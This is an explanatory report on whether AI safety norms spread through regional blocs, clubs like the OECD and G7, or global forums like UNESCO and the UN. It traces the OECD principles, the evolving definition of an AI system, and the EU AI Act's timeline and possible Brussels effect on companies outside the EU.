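# Do AI safety norms spread through regional blocs or global forums?

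## How rules on AI spread between countries, and how to tell the routes apart

Since 2019, governments, international organisations and companies have adopted hundreds of principles, guides and laws on artificial intelligence (AI). Many are closely alike. Documents from different continents call for AI systems that people can understand and oversee, and a growing number put stricter duties on systems that can do more harm. Some of the similarity arose because governments solved the same problem separately, and some came from copying. The copying may have happened through regional organisations such as the European Union (EU), global ones such as the United Nations (UN), or groups of selected states such as the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies.

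If AI rules spread through regional organisations, a state that belongs to a weak one, or to none, may end up without rules, and different regions' rules may diverge until developers have to build a separate system for each. If the rules spread through global bodies, deadlock at the UN does much more harm, because no one else would make up the lost time.

### Norms, blocs, forums and clubs

An AI safety norm is a shared expectation, binding or not, about how people should build, test, use or oversee AI so that it does not cause harm. Both an EU statute and a voluntary guide for companies count. A regional bloc is an organisation that admits members from only one part of the world, such as the EU, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), the African Union or the Gulf Cooperation Council. A global forum is a body or meeting open in principle to all states, such as the UN and its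 agencies. According to Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting*, Egriselda López, El Salvador's ambassador and co-chair of the Dialogue, described it as a universal forum that the member states themselves set up.

A club is a group of selected states from several regions. The OECD, the G7 group of large advanced economies and the network of AI safety institutes (government bodies that test advanced models) are all clubs. They need their own category because many of the early international texts on AI came from them. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the final report of the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of experts serving in a personal capacity, counts how many countries had joined seven initiatives outside the UN, including the OECD's 2019 AI principles and the declaration from the 2023 Bletchley Park summit. Only the seven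 members of the G7 had joined all of them. Another 118 countries had joined none, including 48 of the 54 states in the UN's African group and 44 of the 54 in its Asia-Pacific group. It is therefore misleading to call such initiatives global, because most states had no part in them.

The advisory body's count left out the 2021 recommendation on AI ethics by UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, and two General Assembly resolutions of 2024. It also gave states no credit for belonging to the EU or the African Union. The figure of 118 therefore counts states outside certain limited-membership groups, and some of those states had AI norms from other sources.

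Counting clubs as regional bodies overstates the economic weight of regional blocs. *Global majority is building international AI governance through cooperation, not competition* (Bennett School of Public Policy, Cambridge, 2025) credits "regional forums" representing 62% of the world's economy with a flexible approach of their own. Two of its four forums are the G20, which has members on every inhabited continent, and Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), which has members on both sides of the Pacific. The other two, ASEAN and the African Union, together produce well under a tenth of the world's output. A few bodies fit no category neatly. The Council of Europe, for instance, is a European organisation, but states from outside Europe helped draft its AI treaty.

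### The ways a norm moves

Political scientists call the spread of rules between countries policy diffusion. Most use the definition in *Introduction* (Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett, 2006), which is that diffusion occurs when a government's decisions are "systematically conditioned by prior policy choices made in other countries". To show diffusion, a researcher has to rule out the possibility that each government decided by itself. *Transnational diffusion* (Gilardi, 2012) distinguishes diffusion, which is a process, from convergence, which is an outcome in which policies have grown more alike. If two governments ban political deepfakes in the same month because both have just been through an election full of them, their policies have converged without diffusion.

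Simmons and colleagues sort the mechanisms into coercion, competition, learning and emulation. For AI it helps to divide them a little more finely.

Market pressure is the best documented route. Gilardi recounts the "California effect", which the political scientist David Vogel named after the state's strict car emission rules. Carmakers met the rules to keep selling in California, and once they had paid for the new designs, they had a reason to want equally strict rules at home. The pressure depends on who trades with whom. A study of ISO 14001, a voluntary environmental standard, found that firms adopted it more often in countries that traded heavily with places where it was already common, while overall dependence on exports made no difference. The "Brussels effect", the spread of EU rules beyond the EU, is the best-known case of market pressure.

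Companies can also bring a rule into countries whose governments have made no decision on it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes how a global firm that faces many regimes complies with the strictest, then lobbies the others to match it. The firm's spending on compliance becomes a barrier to smaller rivals. The rule first appears as a product feature or an internal policy, and a law may follow years later or never.

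Imitation means adopting a rule because respectable states have it, whatever its effects. Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink, whose account of norms Gilardi summarises, put the tipping point at roughly a third of potential adopters, after which conformity itself brings rewards. In election monitoring, for example, governments that meant to hold honest votes invited foreign observers, and refusing them then began to look like an admission of planning to cheat. By 2006, observers attended more than 80% of elections in countries where democracy was not yet secure, including some whose rulers intended to cheat. International organisations also imitate each other. E-International Relations' *Diffusion Across International Organizations* lists legitimacy and better prospects of survival among the possible gains from copying similar organisations.

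Learning differs from imitation in that officials look at results. A leading Swiss newspaper, for example, argued for smoking bans by saying that Switzerland could enforce one because Italy had done so without much trouble. Officials sometimes draw the wrong lesson. Several Latin American governments copied Chile's 1981 pension privatisation because savings had jumped, but the jump turned out to have mainly other causes. For AI, the usual channels are model texts, which give drafters ready-made clauses, and peer review, in which officials from other governments examine a state's policy and comment on it. Learning from results is arguably still rare for AI, because few AI laws have been in force long enough to have any.

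Legal obligation gives countries less choice. An EU regulation applies in every member state, including those whose governments voted against it, and a treaty binds the states that ratify it. Gilardi would prefer to exclude such top-down processes from the definition of diffusion, and includes pressure from above only because so many of his colleagues do.

Conditional funding lies somewhere between obligation and choice. The evidence on how well conditions work is mixed. One estimate that Gilardi cites attributes about 40% of the variation in regulatory quality among post-communist countries to the prospect of EU membership. But Latin American governments that depended on World Bank money departed from its advice on important points of pension reform. In AI, the conditions often come with equipment. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes China's model as spreading through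 infrastructure and the terms attached to it, and predicts that developing economies will choose among the available models mainly by adoption cost.

### Regions first, or everyone at once

One of the two main positions on which bodies should govern AI favours regional ones. Louisa Tomar of the Center for International Private Enterprise, writing in Diplomatic Courier in April 2026, held that AI governance at the global level "has largely stalled" and that regional bodies such as ASEAN look better equipped to lower compliance costs and reduce uncertainty for firms. *The quiet regionalisation of AI governance*, an essay published in September 2026 by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, blames US-China rivalry for the stall. On this view, a few like-minded neighbours can legislate faster than the whole world can agree, and they can enforce their rules by tying them to trade. The essay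 concedes that different standards in different blocs could burden developers and that a dominant economy may shape a region's rules to suit itself, but holds that "some form of binding governance is better than none at all".

The essay's examples support clubs of countries at least as well as they support regional blocs. It cites the EU's AI Act to show that regional blocs can act quickly, but the EU has a parliament and a court that ASEAN lacks. Its model for tying AI to trade is an agreement between Singapore and Australia, which are not in the same bloc, and it proposes extending that model through a trans-Pacific trade pact that now includes Britain. Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines all banned the chatbot Grok over deepfakes, but each government acted on its own.

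The UN's advisory body takes the opposing view. It argues that no state or group of states can control AI alone, because firms build and deploy it across borders, and that rules that leave out most countries lack both legitimacy and reach. UN Secretary-General António Guterres made the same case in Geneva in July 2026, according to *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*. He told delegates that every country had a seat at the table for the first time, and that without common ways to test systems, "a patchwork of incompatible rules raises costs, divides the world" and protects no one.

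Taking part in a forum is weak evidence of whether a government changed its rules afterwards, which is what the regional camp cares about. The two camps disagree less than it sounds, since the advisory body expects much of the implementation to happen at national and regional level. They differ over who should write the common text and whether a non-binding text is worth waiting for. 环球网's *如何看待AI治理“第三条道路”的探索* (2026), a Chinese reply to what the Lowy essay called the "third road" in AI governance, tries to join the two positions. It treats regional cooperation as a necessary supplement to the main line and a possible bridge between different systems.

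### Four checks

Four checks help show which body spread a given rule: its timing, its wording, the reason a government gave for adopting it, and what comparable countries outside that body did. Which body ought to spread norms is a separate question.

Timing is the first test because a source has to come before its copy. It can rule out a route but can seldom prove one. Faveri and Bhasin (2026), in *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, warn that policies that appear together may be independent responses to the same events.

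Shared wording is stronger evidence, especially when a government has copied a mistake. Venezuela once copied Mexico's blacklist of tax havens so closely that its law referred to the Mexican constitution. Mexico's list had included Venezuela, so Venezuela blacklisted itself. Such clear evidence is rare. Das and Guha (2026) compare the public lists that governments keep of their own AI systems in *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers*. They point out that similar wording may reflect a common problem or the small stock of phrases available for describing AI. They argue that identifying a route requires evidence of a relationship, such as a borrowed template, technical assistance or officials who belonged to the same professional network. Comparing texts can also miss borrowing when rules differ but serve the same purpose, which the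 Bennett School of Public Policy's *AIxGeo Plural Pragmatism Report* (2026) calls "functional equivalence". Its example is bias, which the EU tackles through legal compliance and ASEAN through voluntary standards and notices to users.

The stated reason for a rule is the source that ministers name, or that preambles and explanatory notes cite. This is often the only direct testimony, but governments have an interest in which source they name. Some have presented reforms they already wanted as demands of the International Monetary Fund, and a minister may likewise prefer to credit a regional partner over a distant group of rich states.

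The last check compares members of the supposed source with similar states outside it. Simmons and colleagues apply this logic to the International Monetary Fund, reasoning that if the Fund spreads a policy, the countries that adopt it should be those that depended most on the Fund's money. Likewise, if a bloc spreads an AI rule, its members should adopt the rule more often, or sooner, than non-member neighbours of similar wealth and trade. This is probably the most informative of the four checks, though states that join a body may already have been inclined towards its rules.

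In an invented example, a club of countries publishes five principles on AI in 2019. In 2023 a regional bloc issues a voluntary guide that repeats all five and adds a template for assessing risk. In 2025 one of the bloc's members, a middle-income state outside the club, adopts national guidelines that contain the principles and the template. The timing fits either source, and so does the wording of the principles, which is identical in all three documents. But of the two sources, only the bloc's guide has the template, and the national version repeats a numbering error from it. In the foreword, the minister thanks the bloc and does not mention the club. A similar neighbour outside the bloc had adopted the five principles, without the template, in 2021.

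So the template came through the bloc. Officials also copied the principles from the regional guide, but the neighbour's example suggests that the principles would have reached the country anyway. If the neighbour had still had no guidelines in 2025, the bloc would deserve more credit for bringing a club's text to a state that might otherwise have gone without. Francis Galton raised a version of this difficulty in 1889. After hearing a paper that compared the marriage customs of different peoples, he objected that some of the customs might be "duplicate copies of the same original".

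ASEAN offers a real parallel. The legal scholar Han-Wei Liu, whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Liu on AI Governance in ASEAN* (2026), finds that ASEAN's AI guides largely match texts from two clubs, the OECD and APEC, and two global bodies, UNESCO and the UN General Assembly. National rules in Vietnam, Thailand, Malaysia and Singapore then differ sharply in scope, in how they classify risk and in who is liable. Whether the route is regional or global depends on which step one looks at, so it is more useful to ask who wrote the text, who passed it on and what each government changed.

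### Words, law and enforcement

What a government has adopted matters as much as where it came from. Adoption has three levels: endorsing principles or publishing a strategy, passing a law that creates duties, and enforcing that law, which takes an authority with staff, inspections and penalties that are actually paid. Soft law, meaning principles, guides and declarations that carry political weight but no legal obligation, reaches only the first level. Norms can spread quickly at one level and hardly at all at the next. In research that Gilardi reviews, trade with partners that protect workers well tends to strengthen labour rights, but the effect is larger on laws than on workplace practice.

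Vietnam illustrates the gap between passing an AI law and enforcing it. Its law took effect on 1 March 2026 and, like the EU's, puts stricter requirements on riskier systems. But existing systems have a year to comply, and those in hospitals, schools and banks have a year and a half (Kashyap, 2026, *If AI Rules Must Wait, Southeast Asia Should Set the Terms*). A count of countries with AI laws would already include Vietnam, although most of the AI its institutions were using when the law took effect faces no deadline before March 2027.

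The same gap appears within a single type of measure, the government AI register. Das and Guha compared 8,368 entries in these registers and similar inventories covering 72 countries. The registers seldom had fields for risks, legal basis or ways to appeal, and those designed to collect the most information often had many blank fields.

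## The OECD's AI principles and who copied them

On 22 May 2019 the OECD adopted its AI principles, the first intergovernmental standard on AI. Any later text that resembles them could be a copy, so they are the natural first case for the four checks.

The OECD had studied AI since 2016. In May 2018 its digital policy committee decided to convene an expert group, and more than 50 people from governments, companies, trade unions, civil society and universities met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. The committee used the group's paper to draft a recommendation, which ministers adopted two months after the committee approved it. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) is not legally binding, but the OECD expects governments that adhere to it to do their best to follow it.

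### What the principles ask

The Recommendation contains five principles for anyone who builds or operates AI and five recommendations for governments. The principles cover inclusive growth and well-being, human rights and democratic values, transparency, robustness and safety, and accountability. Parts of them are fairly concrete. Under transparency, people harmed by an AI system should get enough information to challenge its output. Under accountability, developers should keep track of datasets and decisions so that others can analyse what the system did. The recommendations to governments are broader and include investing in research, adapting regulation and preparing workers for change.

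The OECD updated its definition of an AI system in November 2023 and the rest of the text in May 2024. The 2024 revision added that people should be able to override, repair or retire a system that risks causing undue harm, and it added language on misinformation and environmental sustainability. It also changed some titles, including that of the principle on "human-centred values and fairness", which is now longer and starts with the rule of law. A later document that uses the short title therefore probably draws on the 2019 version.

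Non-members can also adhere. By December 2023, Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Malta, Peru, Romania, Singapore and Ukraine had done so alongside the 38 members, according to an OECD (2024) report to its Council. Those eight, the 38 members and the EU made up the 47 adherents that the OECD (2024) announced with the May revision. The OECD's overview page still gave 47 in July 2026, but the figure looks out of date. Saudi Arabia joined in June 2025 as one of ten non-member adherents, according to Saudi Gazette's *In a boost with global standard, Saudi Arabia joins OECD Recommendation* (2025). Ten non-members, 38 members and the EU make 49 adherents.

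At the end of 2023 the list included 24 of the EU's 27 states, but only one member of the African Union (Egypt) and one of ASEAN (Singapore).

### From the OECD to the G20

The principles reached the G20 within weeks. At their Osaka summit in June 2019, G20 leaders welcomed a set of AI principles that, by the OECD's account, came from its Recommendation. The summit thus extended the principles to six large states that had not adhered to the OECD text and had no formal part in writing it: China, India, Indonesia, Russia, Saudi Arabia and South Africa. Saudi Arabia adhered to the Recommendation six years later.

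This case easily passes the four checks. The G20 principles came a month after the OECD's, and the G20 text names them as its source. But this was one club copying another, and no regional bloc or global forum had yet acted. G20 leaders also gave up very little by welcoming the principles, which are not binding.

### One definition, several authors

The definition of an "AI system" is better evidence of copying than the principles, because two drafters are unlikely to write the same long definition by chance. It also matters more in practice, since a law needs a definition to determine which products it covers. The 2024 OECD report to the Council credits the organisation with the definition in both the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's AI treaty, but the successive versions show a more complicated history.

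| Text | Objectives | Is "content" an output? | What the system influences | Autonomy and later change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, 2019 | "human-defined" | No | "real or virtual environments" | "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" |
| European Commission proposal, 2021 | "human-defined" | Yes | "the environments they interact with" | Not mentioned; a list of techniques instead |
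| European Parliament position, June 2023 | "explicit or implicit" | No | "physical or virtual environments" | "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" |
| OECD, November 2023 | "explicit or implicit" | Yes | "physical or virtual environments" | Systems "vary in their levels of autonomy and adaptiveness after deployment" |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | "explicit or implicit" | Yes | "physical or virtual environments" | "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy"; "may exhibit adaptiveness" |
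| Council of Europe treaty, 2024 | "explicit or implicit" | Yes | "physical or virtual environments" | As in the OECD's 2023 text |

The treaty's negotiators adopted almost all of the OECD's 2023 definition of an AI system. Their main change was to say that outputs "may", rather than "can", influence an environment. The EU's lawmakers changed more. They moved autonomy into the main sentence, using a 2019 phrase that the OECD had just dropped, and made clear that the law can cover a system even if it never adapts after release.

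Some of the wording also seems to have passed from the EU to the OECD. "Content" was in the Commission's proposal two years before the OECD added it to cover generative AI, and the Parliament had "explicit or implicit" and "physical" five months before the OECD did. The OECD gives alignment with other international processes as one reason for replacing "real" with "physical". Officials may also have exchanged drafts, since 22 EU states are OECD members and the EU takes part in its work. The OECD's 2019 version was still the common starting point. Its phrase about "human-defined objectives" was already in the Commission's proposal, and its central idea, a machine-based system whose outputs affect its surroundings, is in every version from the Parliament's onwards.

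### Promotion without legal force

The OECD cannot force governments to follow its AI principles, so it relies on reporting and comparison. In February 2020 it opened the AI Policy Observatory, a public website with a database of national AI policies. Twice a year it invites official contacts in about 70 jurisdictions to report what their governments have done. By January 2024 the database held 1,020 initiatives, 850 of them supplied by adherents to the principles. By then 41 adherents had a national AI strategy, compared with only a few countries in 2017.

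The OECD treats these numbers as signs that governments are implementing the principles, but they are weak evidence. Governments write their own entries, and the most common matches between national strategies and the principles include investing in research and building skills, which a government would probably put in a technology strategy anyway. Explicit use of the principles is stronger evidence. Italy, Korea, Lithuania and Türkiye told the OECD that their national strategies draw on the principles, Denmark and Ireland put them into guidance for public bodies, and Mexico used them for recommendations on personal data. But all of these countries are OECD members, and the evidence comes from an OECD report assessing its own work.

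In the same report, adherents complained that the principles were too general to turn easily into practical measures. Some asked for technical standards and certification, and several also wanted regulation. In July 2024 the OECD partnered with the Global Partnership on AI, a group whose members included India, Serbia and Senegal.

In 2023, under Japan's presidency, the G7 launched the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced a voluntary code of conduct with 11 actions for organisations that develop advanced AI. Member governments then asked the OECD to find ways of monitoring how organisations apply the code, according to the G7's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process* (2024). This led to a public questionnaire, which opened in February 2025. Version 2.0 followed in May 2026 with more tick-box questions, partly so that small companies would take part. The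 questionnaire covers seven themes, from identifying risks to labelling AI-generated content, according to the OECD's *Inside AI risk management*.

By 30 November 2026 the OECD had published 35 reports dated 2026, up from 25 in 2025. Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic reported in both years. According to the OECD, more than 50 organisations had pledged to use the new version, so some had not yet reported. The list is broader than the phrase "advanced AI developers" suggests, since it includes the Paris transport operator RATP and a preparatory school in Korea.

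Thirty of the 35 reports came from G7 countries, and none came from China. French organisations filed none in 2025 and ten in 2026, when France held the G7 presidency. This suggests encouragement from an organisation's own government may matter more than the code itself, though the simpler form could also explain the increase. A wider group of states supports the process but has few companies to report. In an assessment for the Brookings Institution, Meltzer, Mir Teijeiro and colleagues (2026) counted 57 countries and one region in the process's "Friends Group".

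*The HAIP Reporting Framework*, from the OECD, summarises interviews with 11 of the first 19 participating organisations, which found that companies wrote for several audiences, including international bodies and policymakers. That fits market pressure and imitation better than obligation. Organisations have limited incentive to be candid, because the OECD checks that they have answered every question but does not verify the substance. It can remove an organisation whose conduct contradicts its report, but it would have to learn of the contradiction from someone else.

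### A text for 193 states

Two years after the OECD, UNESCO addressed many of the same topics in its Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence. Government experts negotiated the text in April and June 2021. UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting of Experts* (2021) lists about 300 participants, representing 102 of UNESCO's 193 member states and 49 observers. The United States, then outside UNESCO, was one of the observers. According to a UNESCO brochure, all 193 member states adopted the text that November by acclamation, meaning without a counted vote.

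The wider membership changed some of the content. UNESCO's members agreed that nobody should use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance, which the OECD's principles do not rule out. They committed to less on the definition of AI. Their text loosely describes AI systems as processing data in a way that resembles intelligent behaviour, and expressly avoids fixing a single definition, so lawmakers would have found little ready-made wording for a statutory definition.

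The main gain from UNESCO's Recommendation was its reach. For many of the 118 countries that had joined none of the initiatives in the UN advisory body's count, it was probably the first international text on AI they had endorsed. UNESCO's members were at very different stages, so they also asked for practical help. In December 2022 UNESCO launched the Readiness Assessment Methodology, which governments use to find gaps in their laws, institutions and skills.

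Chile was the first country to finish UNESCO's AI readiness assessment, in under a year. A Chilean consultancy under contract to UNESCO carried out the work with a government ministry, according to indicelatam.cl. By 2025 UNESCO had worked with nearly 60 countries, mostly in Africa, the Caribbean and Latin America, according to UNESCO staff cited in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. India launched its report at the AI summit in New Delhi in 2026 (CADE, *UNESCO and India release AI readiness assessment at India AI Impact Summit*, 2026), and Kazakhstan began its assessment that May (AI Spectrum India, *Kazakhstan launches UNESCO’s AI Readiness Assessment Methodology*, 2026).

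"Worked with" includes governments that have not finished, so the number of completed assessments is lower. Even so, UNESCO's tool has reached more governments than have adhered to the OECD principles, and many of them are in regions with few adherents. An assessment can also identify specific gaps, as Cambodia's did when it found that the country had no finalised AI strategy and that its institutions were fragmented. Although Cambodia is outside the OECD, its official contact then entered the report in the OECD's database, as OECD's *Cambodia AI Readiness Assessment (RAM) Report 2025* (2026).

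### Applying the checks

Timing suggests that the norms spread from the OECD rather than from the G20 or UNESCO, but it can't show whether they started with the OECD or the EU, which were drafting at the same time. In April 2019, six weeks before the OECD's ministers met, an EU expert group published guidelines for "trustworthy AI", a term that the OECD text also uses throughout.

Comparing wording gives clear evidence on whether a text copied the OECD's definition, but weak evidence on whether it copied the principles. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) compares a Nigerian bill with the OECD text. The bill calls for transparency, fairness, privacy and accountability but has no provisions on sustainability or inclusive growth. The first four appear in almost every list of AI principles, while sustainability and inclusive growth are more distinctive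 of the OECD's. The overlap therefore does not show that Nigeria's drafters read the OECD text, though they may well have.

The treaty has the clearest stated link to the OECD, because its explanatory report names the OECD's November 2023 definition as the source. The AI Act's preamble calls more vaguely for close alignment with the work of international organisations, to give legal certainty and win wide acceptance.

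Comparison with non-members is the hardest check to apply. In the OECD's figures for January 2024, adherents had logged about 18 initiatives each, and the other jurisdictions in the database about seven each. But adherents are mostly richer, and their governments have more reason to report to the OECD. Nearly every state also endorsed UNESCO's text in 2021, which leaves no real comparison group for the general principles. Okolo and Raji object that the OECD principles gained momentum without most of the countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Most of those countries did not adhere, but they may still have read the principles or borrowed from them.

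The OECD's definition of an AI system is the best evidence that regional bodies draw on texts written by organizations with limited membership. The EU and the Council of Europe both took most of their definitions from it, although the EU had helped to shape it. Liu's finding that ASEAN's guides largely match OECD and other international texts is further evidence.

One objection is that governments can easily copy general principles, while the rules that changed behaviour came from a bloc. In *What Does AI Success Look Like?*, Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2026) compare 13 international and EU documents on AI. They argue that non-binding texts had limited practical effect and that the EU passed the AI Act in response. Figures from a global index of responsible AI support the first claim. Where countries had active frameworks, researchers found evidence of implementation in only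 55% of cases, and in 45% in the Global South, according to EU-Africa Chamber's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*.

Comparing the Hiroshima questionnaire with EU rules gives a rough idea of how much the bloc's rules add. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, compared version 2.0 with the AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. According to its staff in the OECD's *Bridging frameworks*, 80% of the questions concern matters that the EU regime covers, and 58% of those, or a little under half of all the questions, align with it strongly or partly. A company that has done the work to comply with the EU rules can reuse much of it in its OECD report. Answering the questionnaire is voluntary, however, whereas the AI Act binds any provider that sells in the EU.

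## The EU AI Act and companies outside the EU

Because the AI Act binds foreign companies that sell in the EU, some of them may follow the same rules for their customers everywhere. If many do, a regional bloc will have spread safety norms to countries whose governments have adopted no such rules. There is little evidence of this so far, partly because the duties most likely to cause it have not yet taken effect.

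### What the Act requires, and when

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the final text appeared in the EU's Official Journal in July 2024. It regulates AI by risk, and the Commission's official guide to the law, *AI Act*, describes four levels. The highest level covers nine banned practices, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools and, since 2 December 2026, AI that produces sexual images of real people without their consent.

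The second level covers high-risk systems, including software that sorts job applications, marks exams or decides who gets a loan, and AI that serves as a safety component in products such as surgical robots. Companies may sell these systems in the EU only after a conformity assessment, a formal check that the provider manages risks, controls the quality of its data, keeps records and lets people oversee the system. The third level covers chatbots and generators of realistic images, whose providers mainly have to tell people that they are dealing with AI. Everything else, which is most of the AI on the market, carries no new duties.

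During the negotiations, the European Parliament and the member states added a chapter on general-purpose models, which can be used in many different products. The models behind ChatGPT and Gemini are examples. Companies that develop general-purpose models have to document them and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most capable models have further safety duties.

According to *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, a summary by the law firm Cooley, the Act applies to anyone who places AI on the EU market, wherever they are based. It also covers foreign providers whose systems' output is used in the EU, so a Canadian firm that ranks job applicants for a Dutch employer would have to comply even if its software ran in Toronto. Fines for the worst breaches reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover. American firms are the leading suppliers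 of AI to the EU, and Nagrath (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation*, an article for a US think tank, that compliance costs could deter them from investing.

In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems by 16 months for listed uses such as hiring, and by a year for AI in regulated products.

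| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models, without fines |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including notices for chatbots; enforcement for general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | The ban on non-consensual sexual images and AI-generated child abuse material; marking of AI-generated content by systems that were on sale before August 2026 |
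| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for listed uses, such as hiring and credit (originally August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices (originally August 2027) |

Lawmakers gave two main reasons for the delay. Many national authorities were not ready to supervise companies, and the technical standards that would show companies how to comply were late. A company that follows these "harmonised standards" can presume that it meets the law, so their absence makes compliance costlier and less certain. The EU's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its researchers update. The Commission had wanted the high-risk duties to start when the standards were ready. Lawmakers chose fixed dates instead,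 according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a guide by the law firm A&O Shearman.

### Bradford's five conditions

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" in a 2012 article and developed the theory in a 2020 book. She argues that if five conditions are met, the EU can set rules for world markets without persuading any other government, because companies often find it profitable to follow EU rules everywhere.

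For companies to follow EU rules outside Europe, the EU market has to be so large that they would rather comply than leave it. The EU also needs regulatory capacity, meaning the expertise to write workable rules and the power to punish violations. Its rules have to be stricter than those elsewhere, because a company that meets the strictest rules will usually satisfy the others. They also have to apply to something that cannot move away, such as European customers, rather than something like a trading desk, which a bank can shift to another country. Making separate versions of the product has to be expensive, because a company that can cheaply make one version for Europe and another for everyone else has little reason to apply the European rules abroad.

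The AI Act meets some of these conditions easily. The EU market is large, the United States has no general federal law on AI, and a provider cannot escape the Act by moving its offices. The EU's regulatory capacity is more doubtful while the standards are unfinished. Whether it is costly to make a separate EU version depends on the product, and much of the disagreement about the Act's influence is about this condition.

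Commentators also use "Brussels effect" for several different things. The legal scholar Greenleaf, in *EU AI Act*, distinguishes four forms of EU influence:

- EU law applies directly to companies abroad.
- Foreign legislatures copy it, as Chile's might.
- Companies voluntarily extend it to their operations worldwide, which is Bradford's main meaning.
- EU policy enters treaties and technical standards that other countries then adopt.

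An American company that changes its product for European customers is complying with the EU AI Act, which applies to it directly. The company effect occurs only if the company voluntarily makes the same change for customers in Texas or Brazil, where the Act does not require it.

### When one version is cheaper than two

Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, turned the condition about splitting products into a comparison of costs. A company first decides whether to keep selling in the EU. If it does, it has to pay to design a compliant product, so that expense should not affect what it sells elsewhere. It then chooses between selling the EU version everywhere and keeping a second version for the rest of the world.

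A company that sells its EU version everywhere loses some profit if customers elsewhere like it less (L), and pays the running costs of compliance for those who stay (V). If it keeps two versions, it pays for duplicate engineering, testing and support (D). Leaving aside other countries' rules, one global version is cheaper when D is greater than L + V.

A hypothetical company sells hiring software and has €40 million in annual sales outside the EU. The EU version is slower because a person reviews every rejection. If the company sells this version everywhere, it expects to lose €0.8 million a year in profit and spend €0.7 million on records and reviews, a total of €1.5 million. A second version for other markets would cost €2.5 million a year because it would need its own model, tests and engineers. The company therefore sells the EU version everywhere, and job applicants in Canada get a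 human review that Canadian law may not require.

If the same company sells €100 million a year outside the EU, the lost profit and running costs grow in proportion, to €3.75 million. A second version still costs €2.5 million, making it cheaper to split the product. With these figures the break-even point is about €67 million in sales outside the EU, so companies that earn a large share of their income in Europe are more likely to apply EU rules elsewhere. The decision also depends on the rule. A notice telling users that they are talking to a chatbot might cost €50,000 a year to show only in Europe, and a company that expects the notice to put off even a few customers elsewhere would not show it there.

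A company might also gain sales by offering EU-compliant systems elsewhere, for example if employers in Canada treated EU compliance as a mark of quality. The cost of compliance is uncertain. The Commission estimated that the proposed Act would add 6–10% to investment in developing a high-risk system, and a study it had commissioned put the figure at up to 17%.

### A forecast from 2022

About two years before the Act was final, Siegmann and Anderljung applied this reasoning to the Commission's 2021 proposal. They expected the company effect to be partial and strongest among large American technology companies with high-risk systems.

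| Part of the Act | Company effect forecast in 2022 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI in medical devices, toys and machinery | Likely | Duties start in August 2028; machinery will get its own rules |
| Software for hiring and managing workers | Plausible | Duties start in December 2027 |
| Remote biometric identification and legal software | Possible, if buyers come to see EU rules as the gold standard | Duties start in December 2027 |
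| Credit scoring, education, policing and infrastructure | Unlikely, because these markets are mostly regional | Duties mostly start in December 2027 |
| General-purpose models | Likely for some | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
| Notices about chatbots and generated content | Likely for some, but weak | Duties since August 2026 |
| Bans | Mostly unlikely | First eight since February 2025 |

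They also expected some requirements to spread beyond the EU more easily than others. Once a company has set up risk management, record-keeping and cybersecurity for its EU product, extending them to other customers may cost little, and removing them could mean rebuilding the system. Chinese companies seemed less likely to apply EU rules at home, because most sold only in China and the others already made separate products for foreign markets.

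In a Brookings essay from the same year, *The EU AI Act will have global impact*, Alex Engler was more sceptical, expecting important effects in some markets but not a comprehensive international standard set by Europe alone. The two forecasts still agreed that the effect would vary by sector. Neither has been properly tested, because the high-risk duties central to both do not yet apply. The evidence so far concerns what companies write about the Act and how they have responded to other EU laws.

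### Companies that cite the Act

The Thomson Reuters Foundation's July 2026 analysis covered how 2,973 companies govern their use of AI. Of those that cited the AI Act in their disclosures, 47% had their headquarters outside the EU, Hajdari reports in the Euronews article *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules*. The Foundation called this evidence of a Brussels effect that was "not yet broad-based".

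That 47% is a share of roughly 205 companies, or about 7% of the sample. Only 13% of the sample had a formal framework for governing AI, and 53% of those companies cited the Act. About 96 of the companies that cited it, or 3% of the sample, were from outside the EU.

Interpreting the 47% also requires knowing what share of all companies in the sample were based outside the EU. If it were 80%, a made-up figure for illustration, about 4% of non-EU companies would be citing the Act, compared with 18% of EU companies. The 47% would also rise if EU companies stopped mentioning the Act.

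A company headquartered outside the EU falls under the Act if it sells AI in the EU, so the data cannot show, as Hajdari writes, that nearly half of the companies citing the Act have no legal obligation to follow it. American companies make up 35% of the non-EU group, and more than half of them are in information technology, where European customers are common. Many are probably preparing to meet legal obligations. Some of the largest, including Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, have aligned with parts of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, and the Foundation says they did so to keep their access to the European market.

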